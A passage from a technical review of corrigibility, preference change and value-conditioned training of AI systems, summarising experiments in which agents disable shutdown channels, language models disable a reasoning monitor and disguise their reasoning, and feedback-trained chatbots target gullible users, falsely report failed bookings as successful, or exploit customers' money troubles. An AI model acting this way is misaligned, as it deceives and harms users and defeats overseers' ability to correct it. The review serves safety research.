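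2. Estimate Q(s, a₀), the total discounted reward that the original goal would yield if the agent took the action in state s and refused revisions.
3. Reward the agent with this estimate whichever version it chooses, and add a small bonus δ if it chooses a₁.
4. Give the reward after the agent has chosen but before the action takes effect, and set the discount factor to zero, so that later rewards count for nothing.

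The new reward is therefore

R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a₀) + δ if i = 1, and Q(s, a₀) if i = 0.

If the agent can refuse a revision without penalty, it gains nothing by spending effort to prevent one. It then gets the same credit for accepting as for refusing, so the bonus determines its choice. The bonus doesn't depend on whether a revision arrives, so the agent has no reason to provoke one.

Hudson calls ignoring later rewards *myopia*. An agent that counted them would want to keep its goal so that it could go on collecting them. A myopic agent still considers the long-term results of each action, because Q already includes them. But an ordinary prediction of reward falls when a revision is likely, so even a myopic agent would choose actions that prevent revisions. Hudson avoids this by making the prediction conditional on refusal.

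The earlier numbers show how the methods differ, taking 40 for the transformation to be what the old goal would still get after a change:

| Choice | Uncompensated reward | With compensation | Hudson's transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the revision | 40 | 100 | 100 + δ |
| Refuse for free | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pay 5 to prevent it | 95 | 95 | 95 + δ at most |

In complex tasks, nobody can calculate Q exactly, so a critic has to learn it. Hudson suggests building the actor and the critic into one network, so that the critic's predictions can reasonably be treated as the actor's own beliefs. When no revision arrives, a₀ and a₁ have the same results, so experience with either one improves both estimates. For cases where a revision does arrive, the critic needs training examples of what happens after a refusal. Training must therefore sometimes leave the old goal in place despite a request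 to change it, which is easier to arrange in a simulation than with a real principal.

Hudson proves several results about an agent that pursues the transformed goal perfectly. The agent is corrigible in the sense that its best actions would stay the same if someone guaranteed that its goal would survive every revision sent through the approved channels. Until the first request arrives, it achieves the original goal as well as an agent that pursues that goal directly. It has no reason to stop people from interrupting an action halfway. It also has no reason to tamper with its goal, because its reward is settled before the action has any effect.

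The proofs assume that the original goal places no value on the agent continuing to have that goal. The result about performance also assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent holds. An action that prevents revisions without setting back the agent's goal remains as good as any other, so Hudson advises ensuring that disrupting the revision channels sets the goal back at least slightly. An extended version addresses one weakness of indifference by penalising the agent for creating other agents that would resist revision, but it requires designers to know which actions would create such agents.

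Hudson tested the method in two grid environments. In one, an agent had to cross two tiles that each had a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown request. Only one tile was an approved channel, and each had a button that disabled it. Across 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted the approved shutdown in 89% of tests when both tiles were active and 92% when only the approved one was, about as often as the requests arrived. None of the four other methods reached 10%. Agents that could not refuse often disabled the approved channel instead, in 63% and 80% of tests.

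The other experiment involved an actual change of goal. An agent earned 1 point for each fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a request to switch to picking only ripe ones. Where fruit was plentiful, agents with the transformed goal accepted a change in 98% of tests, compared with 5% for standard agents. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid the supervised fruit, picking 0.3 per test compared with 7.8 for standard agents. They also picked fewer ripe fruit than standard agents did. Agents that were instead given a large bonus for accepting changes did so in 96% of tests where fruit was plentiful. Where it was scarce, they accepted in 74% of tests, compared with 95% for agents with the transformed goal.

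Accepting the change in this experiment meant handing control to a separate policy that Hudson had already trained to prefer ripe fruit. The original agent never had to find out what the principal now wanted or act on it, so the result is good evidence that the agent allowed itself to be replaced, but it doesn't show deference. An agent with fixed preferences that accepts replacement is much safer than one that resists it, but the principal still has to notice the problem and arrange the replacement.

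Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using prompts instead of training. The prompt told the models to exploit the tests in coding tasks that they could not pass otherwise. Another model monitored their reasoning, and their code would not run if the monitor caught them. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%, although one model, Kimi-K2.5, had made most of these attempts.

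This is weaker evidence than the grid experiments. The new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the drop to 1% could just be the result of following a direct instruction. Hudson expects that applying the transformation in training would teach it more robustly, but leaves testing this to further experiments.

### Noticing that the principal has changed course

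An assistant that is willing to follow a revision still has to notice it. In *Dreaming to Assist*, DeCastro, Silva and colleagues (2024) studied this with a simulated racing car, where an assistant adds its own steering and acceleration to the driver's. Some simulated drivers wanted to overtake the car ahead and others wanted to stay behind it, and each kept the same intention throughout a training episode. The assistant learned to infer that intention from labelled examples, and its reward depended partly on how well it served the inferred intention.

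In a later test, DeCastro and colleagues replaced the driver at a random moment with one who had the opposite intention, running 50 episodes in each direction. The assistants' training had included no such switches. In the episodes they show in detail, the assistant identified the driver's intention with over 90% accuracy before the switch. Accuracy then dropped sharply and recovered to about 90% or more within four to eight seconds. The assistant also gave struggling drivers more useful help than a version that didn't infer intentions.

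An assistant trained on goals that change only between episodes can learn to follow a change within one, at least when it keeps watching the driver. But both intentions appeared in training, so an assistant that had stored "overtake" and "stay behind" would recover equally well if it kept checking which one applied. The assistant also couldn't prevent the switch, so the test couldn't show whether it would resist.

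Language models often miss changes in preference that people imply but don't state. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests for this using six months of simulated conversation with each of 360 users. A life event during those months, such as becoming a chief executive, might change what a user wants. The user mentions the event but not the new preference. The model then picks the best of five replies, one of which suits the outdated preference.

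The best of 25 models chose correctly 52.8% of the time. When the models were wrong, they picked the outdated reply 29% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. This excess was small but appeared in all 25 models. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations for 200 questions, the models scored 27% and 58%. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, so much of the difficulty lay in inferring the new preference. *ACCORD* (2026) reports similar trouble with preferences that emerge or change during shopping and travel planning.

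Models can also fail when the change is explicit. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly updated a piece of information and asked for its current value. Of 333 errors by the small model Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were earlier values of the same item. In a related test with conversations about preferences, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the model's internal activity. Even when the model answered with an old value, the classifier gave the current one an average probability of 85%. The model's internal activity still contained the current value, but the model attended more to the older ones. Redirecting its attention corrected most of these errors without retraining.

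Stronger models handle the simple cases but can fail on long records. Given warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state, and Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when they received a summary of the current state.

An assistant that keeps pursuing a preference after the principal has changed it may hold that preference as a fixed value, or may have lost track of the change. A test of deference can check whether the assistant lost track by asking it what the principal now wants. If it answers correctly but still pursues the old goal, it is much less likely to have missed the change.

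## How rewarding preference-tracking can encourage manipulation

Besides resisting revisions, an agent may gain by talking its principal into an easier goal.

Suppose the principal wants item A, and the agent gets a reward of 4 for delivering it. Item B is easier to deliver well, so the agent would get 10 for delivering B to a principal who wanted it. Persuading the principal to want B reduces the agent's reward by 1. If the trainer scores each delivery by what the principal wants at that moment, the agent gets 4 for delivering A, but 10 − 1 = 9 for persuading the principal to want B and then delivering it.

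The reward that teaches an agent to follow changes in preference therefore also pays it to cause them. A system with fixed values for A would have no use for persuasion, but it would earn only 4, so training would select against it along with an honest deferential system. (Compensation would cancel the gain of 6 and leave persuasion worth 3, if the trainer could estimate both values correctly.)

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

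*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. Its main example is a child who asks a parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is the easier career, so the child gets a reward of 10 for aiming to be a banker, compared with 1 for aiming to be a doctor.

If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. This makes the learning process *riggable*. To define the term, write h for the full history of an episode, P(R | h) for the probability that the process gives to reward function R after that history, and π for the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. The process is unriggable if the average reward function it arrives at,

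Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R,

is the same for every policy, from any point in the episode onwards. Otherwise it is riggable.

A riggable process can lead an agent to act against every goal it might end up with. Suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both the banker and the doctor reward functions. Asking the father would then score higher under either one. The child still asks the mother, because doing so yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields 1.

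A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree and the child just doesn't know which career they favour. If μ stands for a possible environment, the condition is

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The agent's actions affect its evidence about μ, but they have no effect on which reward function goes with each μ.

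Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes still allow manipulation. In another of the paper's examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if the other side wins instead. Each reward function has a one-half chance of being selected whatever the agent does, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

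Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a grid-world version of the career question. In one case, both parents would have said "doctor", but an agent that asked neither gave the two goals equal weight. The agent learned to avoid its parents and go straight for the banker's money. It estimated the value of this at ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, including a small penalty for moving, while the value under the correct reward function was −0.1.

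They show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened under some fixed default policy. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes down in an hour's time can write its own. It gains nothing by tampering with what is written if it is instead told to maximise the function that person would have written had nobody switched the agent on.

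Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process which people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Avoiding this means deciding many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". That is a serious practical drawback, because deference has to cover revisions that nobody planned for.

### Which preferences to score

A trainer who lets principals revise their preferences has to decide whether the earlier or later preferences determine the reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. It isn't obvious which of these requests the assistant should follow.

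Their model treats the person's state of mind θ, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, as something that the agent's actions can change. A trainer could score an episode in at least three ways:

- by initial preferences: Σ_t R(s_t, a_t; θ_0)
- by current preferences: Σ_t R(s_t, a_t; θ_t)
- by final preferences: Σ_t R(s_t, a_t; θ_H), where H is the end of the episode

The table applies these options to items A and B, assuming each item is worth nothing to a principal who wants the other. The last row adds a fourth option, scoring by what the principal would have wanted without the agent's influence.

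| Preferences scored | Deliver A without persuasion | Persuade, then deliver B | Deliver B, then persuade | Best delivery if the principal switches to B unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 4 | −1 | −1 | A |
| Current (at delivery) | 4 | 9 | −1 | B |
| Final | 4 | 9 | 9 | B |
| Without the agent's influence | 4 | −1 | −1 | B |

Scoring by initial preferences removes the incentive for persuasion here, but it also rewards the agent for ignoring genuine revisions, which defeats the purpose of including them. It can also entrench a bad starting point. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. If Bob already believes them at the start of the episode, scoring by his initial preferences rewards the system for maintaining those beliefs and for restoring them if he begins to have doubts.

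Rewarding an assistant for satisfying a person's initial preferences can even encourage it to change the person. Suppose Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate it if he became one. The assistant would be rewarded for pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, however miserable he became.

Scoring by current preferences makes it worthwhile to convert Bob. He starts out disliking conspiracy content, so the first exposure scores −100. After that he likes it, and each further exposure scores 100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him is the best policy for any episode of at least that length. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for a simple class of cases in which the person can change only once. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than any achievable without it, a long enough episode always creates an incentive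 to change the person.

Rewarding the system according to Bob's final preferences is even worse, because once converted, he approves of the first exposure too. Manipulating him then earns reward even in a one-step episode. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, since raters judge a reply after it has affected them.

Shortening the episode is only a partial remedy. It rules out slow persuasion, but a headline that tricks people into clicking works in a single step, and the resulting loss of trust only shows up over a longer period.

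Scoring revision episodes by current preferences is sound only if the agent can't affect the revision. If it can, the best of these options is to score by what the principal would have wanted without the agent's influence. That row of the table has the right answer in every column, but someone has to find out what the principal would have wanted.

### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Ratings from users are a reward of this kind, since a chatbot's replies can affect how people rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training a model on such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards replies rated thumbs-up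 and away from those rated thumbs-down.

One of their settings resembles the example with A and B. Simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who tried it enjoyed it and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the harmful consequences, and far more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic because it assumes the harmful choice is always pleasant.

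Another setting imitated therapy, with users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Some were "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour, while the others gave good ratings to sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, this information hinted that gameable users were gullible or overdependent, but the result held without such hints.

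This is a warning for training with varied principals. The model had learned to tell from cues which users would reward bad advice. Because it adapted to each user and its users were satisfied, it would look highly responsive to what people want if judged by ratings alone. A test of deference that averages over many principals could easily miss this. After training with 2% gameable users, the model scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

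The obvious safeguards did not work well. Adding ordinary safety examples, in some runs up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but it backfired in a setting where the model booked tickets. Instead of claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, as it had learned to do without the filter, the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination.

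Williams and colleagues did not test real users, who might be harder to fool. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which also trained models on simulated audiences, points out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up information.

Later evidence from real users is mixed. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. When users had clearly acted against their values because of what Claude said, ratings were well below average, often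 because the users expressed regret. But when users had adopted false beliefs, ratings were still above average, which suggests that they hadn't noticed.

Training directly on those ratings could therefore reward the wrong behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts human judgements and supplies the reward in training. Theirs was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowerment. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies, so the preference model was less of a danger than raw ratings but offered no real protection.

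Models can also single out vulnerable people without any training on user feedback, if someone gives them a reason to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models hidden instructions to steer customers towards options the models would not otherwise recommend. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but when given the instruction, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

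Fourteen of the models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 of them used the customer's distress or money trouble to do so. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was the exception, pushing the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. The experiment shows that most of these models could already do what training on preferences might reward. It doesn't show that such training produces manipulation, because the goal came from the instructions.

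### Removing the incentive

One remedy is to make the principal's revisions independent of the agent's actions. In a simulation, the trainer can randomly decide before the episode starts whether and when the principal will switch from A to B. Persuasion then can't change the principal's preference, so an agent that tries it and delivers A earns 4 − 1 = 3 instead of 4. This satisfies the definition of an uninfluenceable process, and the agent still has to follow revisions to earn full reward.

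Scripting the principal's preferences removes the reward for manipulation only if the simulated principal follows the script. The users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues were language models, and the chatbot could influence them. Real people don't follow a script either, which brings back the problem of ties. If manipulation never increases reward in training, an agent that objects to manipulating its principal will behave the same there as one that manipulates whenever doing so increases its reward. Because failed attempts slightly reduce its reward, the second agent learns that persuasion doesn't work in this environment, but it may later find out that persuasion works on people.

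A second remedy is to score the agent by preferences that it did not affect, as in the last row of the table. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show how to do this. Their method scores an action a by

u(outcome of a, θ_ā),

where θ_ā is what the principal's preferences would have been if the agent had taken a default action ā instead. They illustrate it with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, which is worth 10, and the long path is worth only 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent that plans as if the person's position were beyond its influence takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, it notices and takes the short one. With preferences in place of positions, such an agent would follow revisions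 without having any incentive to cause them.

Nobody can observe what a real person would have wanted if the conversation had gone differently. Farquhar and colleagues note that beyond a single step, even experiments can't settle this without further assumptions, so the trainer needs a model of how the person's preferences develop. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) raises a deeper difficulty, reviewing decades of evidence that people often form preferences while being asked about them. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment if they hear its survival rate rather than its death rate, although both describe the same odds. In such cases the trainer may have no earlier preference to score.

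Removing the incentive to change users' preferences also doesn't stop a system from changing them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender system whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

Another problem is that some influence is good. Suppose the agent knows that item A contains peanuts and that the principal is allergic to them. If the agent tells the principal about the peanuts, the principal will switch to B. But the principal would still have wanted A without the agent's influence, so the trainer would reward the agent for delivering A.

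The third remedy is to penalise influence directly. In the example with A and B, any penalty above 5 would make persuasion worth less than 4. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed such a penalty for systems that choose what people see online, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences, and compared those changes with "safe" ones, such as those expected if users saw random content. In simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point. By their measure, it did 35% worse than a short-sighted recommender, which did 40% worse than one trained with the penalty. The penalised system still attracted engagement.

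The researchers accept that no list of safe changes will be complete, so the penalty will also fall on harmless ones. The comparison is also harder for an assistant that gives advice, because receiving random advice is not much like having no adviser. Slow influence may be hard to measure at all. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalised models but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts a user's wishes towards its own goals while appearing to serve them. Waiting to see whether a new preference lasts may not reveal this influence. In an experiment with 120 people, *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that changes in behaviour caused by manipulative replies persisted after the interaction. A penalty for changing preferences would also give the agent a reason not to mention the peanuts.

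In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose a more permissive rule that allows influence if every version of the person that could result would prefer it to the agent doing nothing. Teaching someone a skill might qualify. But applying the rule requires a complete account of what each version would want, and a single objection blocks an action. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is doing nothing. Even the peanut warning might fail, because a principal who doesn't yet know about the peanuts still rates A above B.

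## Conditioning language models on stated values

A language model takes text as input, so a trainer can describe the principal's values to it directly. In *value-conditioned training*, each input contains a description of a principal's values and a request, and the trainer rewards responses that fit the description. The description usually goes in the *system message*, text that a developer places before the user's conversation. Adding a principal requires only a new description, so a trainer can include thousands of principals in one model's training.

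### One request, two right answers

The reward r(v, x, y) measures how well the response y answers the request x by the standard of v, a description of values. The trainer has to pair the same request with different descriptions. If travel questions always came with descriptions of a taste for order, and career questions with descriptions of ambition, the model could learn one kind of answer for each topic and ignore the descriptions.

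The pair below avoids this. It adapts a travel question from experiments by Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Values in the input | Prefer clarity, predictability and structure | Tolerate uncertainty and leave room for flexibility |
| Request | "I have ten days in Portugal. How should I plan them?" | "I have ten days in Portugal. How should I plan them?" |
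| Preferred response | Set the whole itinerary in advance | Book the flights and decide the rest on the way |
| Rejected response | Book the flights and decide the rest on the way | Set the whole itinerary in advance |

Trainers often use such pairs in *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Let m measure how much more the model favours the fixed itinerary than it did before training. With σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), the loss that training tries to reduce is −log σ(m) for the first version and −log σ(−m) for the second. A model that ignores the description has the same m in both, so its total loss is

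−log σ(m) − log σ(−m),

which is never less than 2 log 2, or about 1.39. It reaches that minimum at m = 0, where training has changed nothing. A model that reads the description can make m large in the first version and very negative in the second, which brings the total close to 0.

Mixing opposed preferences without describing them has a different effect. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three models on survey answers from two demographic groups, mixed in varying proportions, with nothing in the input to indicate which group an answer came from. On the questions covered in training, the models favoured the larger group by more than its share of the data.

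Balanced data did not always undo this. When Liu and colleagues applied DPO with equal numbers of answers from each group to models that already favoured one group, the models changed little. The formula helps explain why, since m is measured from the model's starting point and balanced data without descriptions fit best at m = 0.

### Origins in system messages and safety rules

By 2024, developers could describe preferences in a system message, but open models often failed to act on unfamiliar ones. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, suspected this was because most of the models' training used one generic message, such as "You are a helpful assistant". For each of 66,000 requests, they had GPT-4 Turbo write three system messages with different values and a response to suit each message. For a request about comparing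 two strings in Python, one message described readers who knew basic programming and wanted to see several solutions.

For preference training, the rejected response was written for one of the other two messages. Both responses could be good, so the model had to learn which reader it was writing for. But each request appeared in only one such pair, so the data lacked the full reversal in the Portugal example.

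Lee and colleagues tested the resulting model, Janus, on 921 prompts with new system messages. Human judges preferred it to a 2023 version of GPT-4, or considered both responses good, in 66% of comparisons. On a five-point scale, another model rated Janus 4.17, compared with 4.01 for a version trained on the same responses without the system messages, so including them in training helped. But Janus scored only slightly lower when tested without system messages, so these scores partly reflect the general quality of its writing.

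Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, applied the same idea to safety rules. A game studio may need violent scenes that another customer of the same model would forbid. The researchers defined eight categories of risky content, which gives 2⁸ = 256 sets of permissions, and worded each set in ten ways. They paired every training request with several sets of rules, some that allowed it and some that didn't.

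Penalties determined which response to prefer. A response received a small penalty for each kind of permitted risk it contained, a medium one for failing to answer, and a large one for each kind of forbidden risk. If a user asks for a battle scene, a violent scene therefore scores better than a refusal only when the rules allow violence.

In the tests, each response scored between 0 and 1 for helpfulness, or below 0 if it broke the rules. Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 0.18 to 0.41 under rules of the kinds it had trained on. Under rules about weapons, drugs and sexual content, which Zhang and colleagues had held out of training, the average rose from 0.09 to 0.29. The untrained model also did worse under the held-out rules, so the trained model's lower score there is weak evidence of memorisation. But training also raised the share of helpful responses that broke the held-out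 rules from 2.9% to 8%.

The researchers also removed GPT-4o's tendency to refuse, without training it on the rules. It then broke the rules in 24% of its responses, up from less than 1%, and its overall score fell. Even a model that never refuses has to work out what a particular set of rules allows.

### Reward models that read the standard

Value-conditioned training needs a grader that can score responses against any description of values. A conventional reward model learns one standard from human comparisons, so each new standard requires new comparisons. A *principle-following reward model* instead takes the standard as part of its input.

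In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles, such as favouring concise language without jargon. They trained a reward model on 150 of them and kept 50 for testing. For each request and principle, several language models wrote responses, four strong models scored them, and an algorithm found a ranking that most of the four agreed on. Human annotators checked the test rankings but not the training rankings.

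The reward model started as Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose language model. During training, it wrote several evaluations of the same list of responses, each with reasoning, scores and a ranking. An evaluation received more reward the closer its ranking was to the agreed ranking, and swapping a good response with a bad one reduced the reward more than swapping two of similar quality. The training algorithm then reinforced the evaluations that received more reward than the others in their group.

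| Model | Pairs ranked correctly under unseen principles |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3% |
| Trained and tested without the principles | 67.4% |
| Trained by imitating the agreed evaluations | 62.3% |

Imitation left the model worse than no training, although it used the same data as reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues think that the model memorised the examples under imitation, whereas reinforcement learning taught it to apply principles more generally. If so, varied descriptions aren't enough by themselves, and the training method also matters.

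The 50 test principles came from the same pool as the 150 training principles, and all of them concern the content, structure, tone, logic or style of a text. The results are good evidence that the model can apply new standards of writing, but weaker evidence that it can do the same with moral values, whose descriptions leave more to interpretation.

Yu and colleagues also used their reward model to train an assistant. They used a single principle, which required the assistant to refuse harmful requests gently, suggest alternatives and avoid refusing safe requests. The assistant improved without any new human comparisons. But because the principle never changed, the assistant could have learned it as a fixed value, even though the reward model could have applied a different one. To train the assistant to follow principles, the trainer would have to vary them between episodes and show each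 one to the assistant as well as the reward model.

### Values from a questionnaire

Real people usually hold several principles at once. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) started with questionnaire responses from 959 Americans that measured how strongly each person held 19 basic values. From these, they chose 152 profiles that differed as much as possible.

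Their system first selects the values that matter for the question. It multiplies each value's relevance (0, 0.5 or 1) by the person's score on that value, relative to their own average, and keeps the two values with the highest results. Suppose someone with relative scores of 1.2 on adventure, 0.9 on family and 0.4 on achievement asks about a promotion in another city. If adventure has a relevance of 0.5 and the other two have a relevance of 1, the results are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, so the advice should emphasise family and adventure.

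Poole and Jahanbakhsh also used DPO to train a separate *adapter*, a small set of additional weights, for each of the 19 values. The system loads the adapters for the two selected values and names those values in the prompt. They tested the system by comparing each person's ranking of the relevant values with the ranking that another model inferred from the response. The correlation was 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8B without information about the person, 0.29 when the prompt contained the full profile, 0.37 when it contained only the selected values, and 0.52 with the adapters as well.

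Human readers noticed a smaller difference. They rated the presence of the selected values at 4.62 out of 6 when the prompt named them and 4.44 when it didn't. (This comparison did not include the adapters.)

The system adapted to the 152 profiles, none of which had appeared in training. But its design is close to a stored set, with 19 trained values and a rule for choosing among them. Testing it on new people therefore doesn't show whether it could serve someone whose values lie outside the set.

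The system was worst at expressing values such as power and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that these values conflict with the model's cautious, prosocial defaults. Their experiment didn't test where those defaults came from, but training that favours one of two conflicting values can make the other harder to elicit.

### How one-sided training weakens steerability

Dierking and colleagues studied this effect on *steerability*, which is how reliably a model acts on a value described in its instructions, including one it does not favour by default. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. The answers represent opposite poles of six cultural dimensions:

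| Dimension | One pole | Opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Defend your view against a team leader | Defer to the leader's experience |
| Individualism | Put loyalty to the group first | Put personal choice first |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Leave travel plans open | Set the itinerary in advance |
| Achievement | Value relationships and work-life balance | Value career standing and earnings |
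| Long-term orientation | Favour nearer-term outcomes | Persevere and save for later benefits |
| Indulgence | Curb excessive recreation | Welcome recreation for its enjoyment |

For each of the twelve poles, the researchers trained a fresh copy of a model to choose that pole's answers. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the target answer. They also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning with a learned reward model on Llama-3.1. The training data left out every question about work or family and a third of the remaining questions.

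The researchers then tested three things. They asked each question neutrally to find the model's default. They asked it again with a firm instruction to follow one pole and then the other, and counted the model as steerable on that question only if it followed both. Finally, they described each pole and asked which answer expressed it, which tests *recognition*. These are the averages for Llama-3.1 on held-out questions, including the results of a later repair:

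| | Before training | After one-sided supervised training | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either pole when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answers for both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |

After one-sided training, the model almost always gave the answer that matched the side it was trained on, whatever values the instructions described. The results were much the same for questions about work and family, so the model had learned something more general than a list of answers. The other two models showed the same pattern.

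A model can develop a strong default and remain largely steerable. GPT-4.1 mini developed a nearly complete default at every strength of DPO tested. It remained steerable on more than 80% of questions at the weakest setting, but on fewer than 25% at the strongest.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning from a reward model shows why the default becomes so strong. This kind of training usually maximises

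E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base),

where the second term penalises the model π for moving away from the original model π_base, and a larger β weakens the penalty. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If one answer earns Δ more than the other, its odds grow by a factor of exp(βΔ). With Δ = 0.1 and β = 50, that is a factor of about 148.

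Preference labels from a divided population can still produce a one-sided reward. When 75% of the labels favoured one pole and 25% the other, the reward model scored the majority's pole higher on nearly every question. At the highest β, the resulting models chose that pole by default 93% of the time, about as often as after unanimous labels.

In value-conditioned training, the reward gap changes sign with the description. In the Portugal example, the odds of the itinerary would grow by a factor of exp(βΔ) under one description and shrink by the same factor under the other. Stronger training would then push the model to follow each description instead of weakening its response to one of them.

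The figure of 0.9% comes from multiple-choice questions and overstates the loss. Dierking and colleagues also asked Llama-3.1 to answer in its own words, and another model rated its answers from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 7 was full agreement with the requested pole. Llama's rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12 when it was instructed to take the pole opposed to its training. It could still argue for a position it would no longer select from two options.

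In this written format, reinforcement learning also reduced steerability at every β, but the models trained with a low β ended up less steerable than those trained with the highest β. The reduction depended more on the length of training than on β.

### Training a model to recognise the other side

A model may fail to follow a described value because it can't tell which answer fits, or because it can tell but gives another answer anyway. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. In most cases where the models failed to follow an instruction, they also failed the recognition test, and only a small minority were "won't" failures.

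The researchers then took the Llama-3.1 models after one-sided training and gave them only recognition exercises on the training questions. Each exercise described a pole and asked which of two answers matched it, without telling the model to adopt the pole. Steerability recovered fully, while the default mostly stayed on the trained pole. The recovery extended to the held-out topics of work and family, where steerability reached 94% and 93%. How well the default held varied, and in one of the twelve runs it fell to 35%.

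The repair doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability. Before any training, Llama-3.1 could follow both poles on 88% of questions but recognise both on only 76%, so it sometimes followed a description without passing the recognition test. When Dierking and colleagues repeated the experiment with political survey questions, one-sided training reduced steerability from 46% to 31% even though recognition improved from 13% to 33%.

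They also point out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the improvement may come from transfer between two closely related tasks. The recognition exercises are very close to value-conditioned training, because the same question appears with opposed descriptions and only the description determines the right answer. The improvement therefore supports value-conditioned training at least as well as it supports the explanation in terms of recognition.

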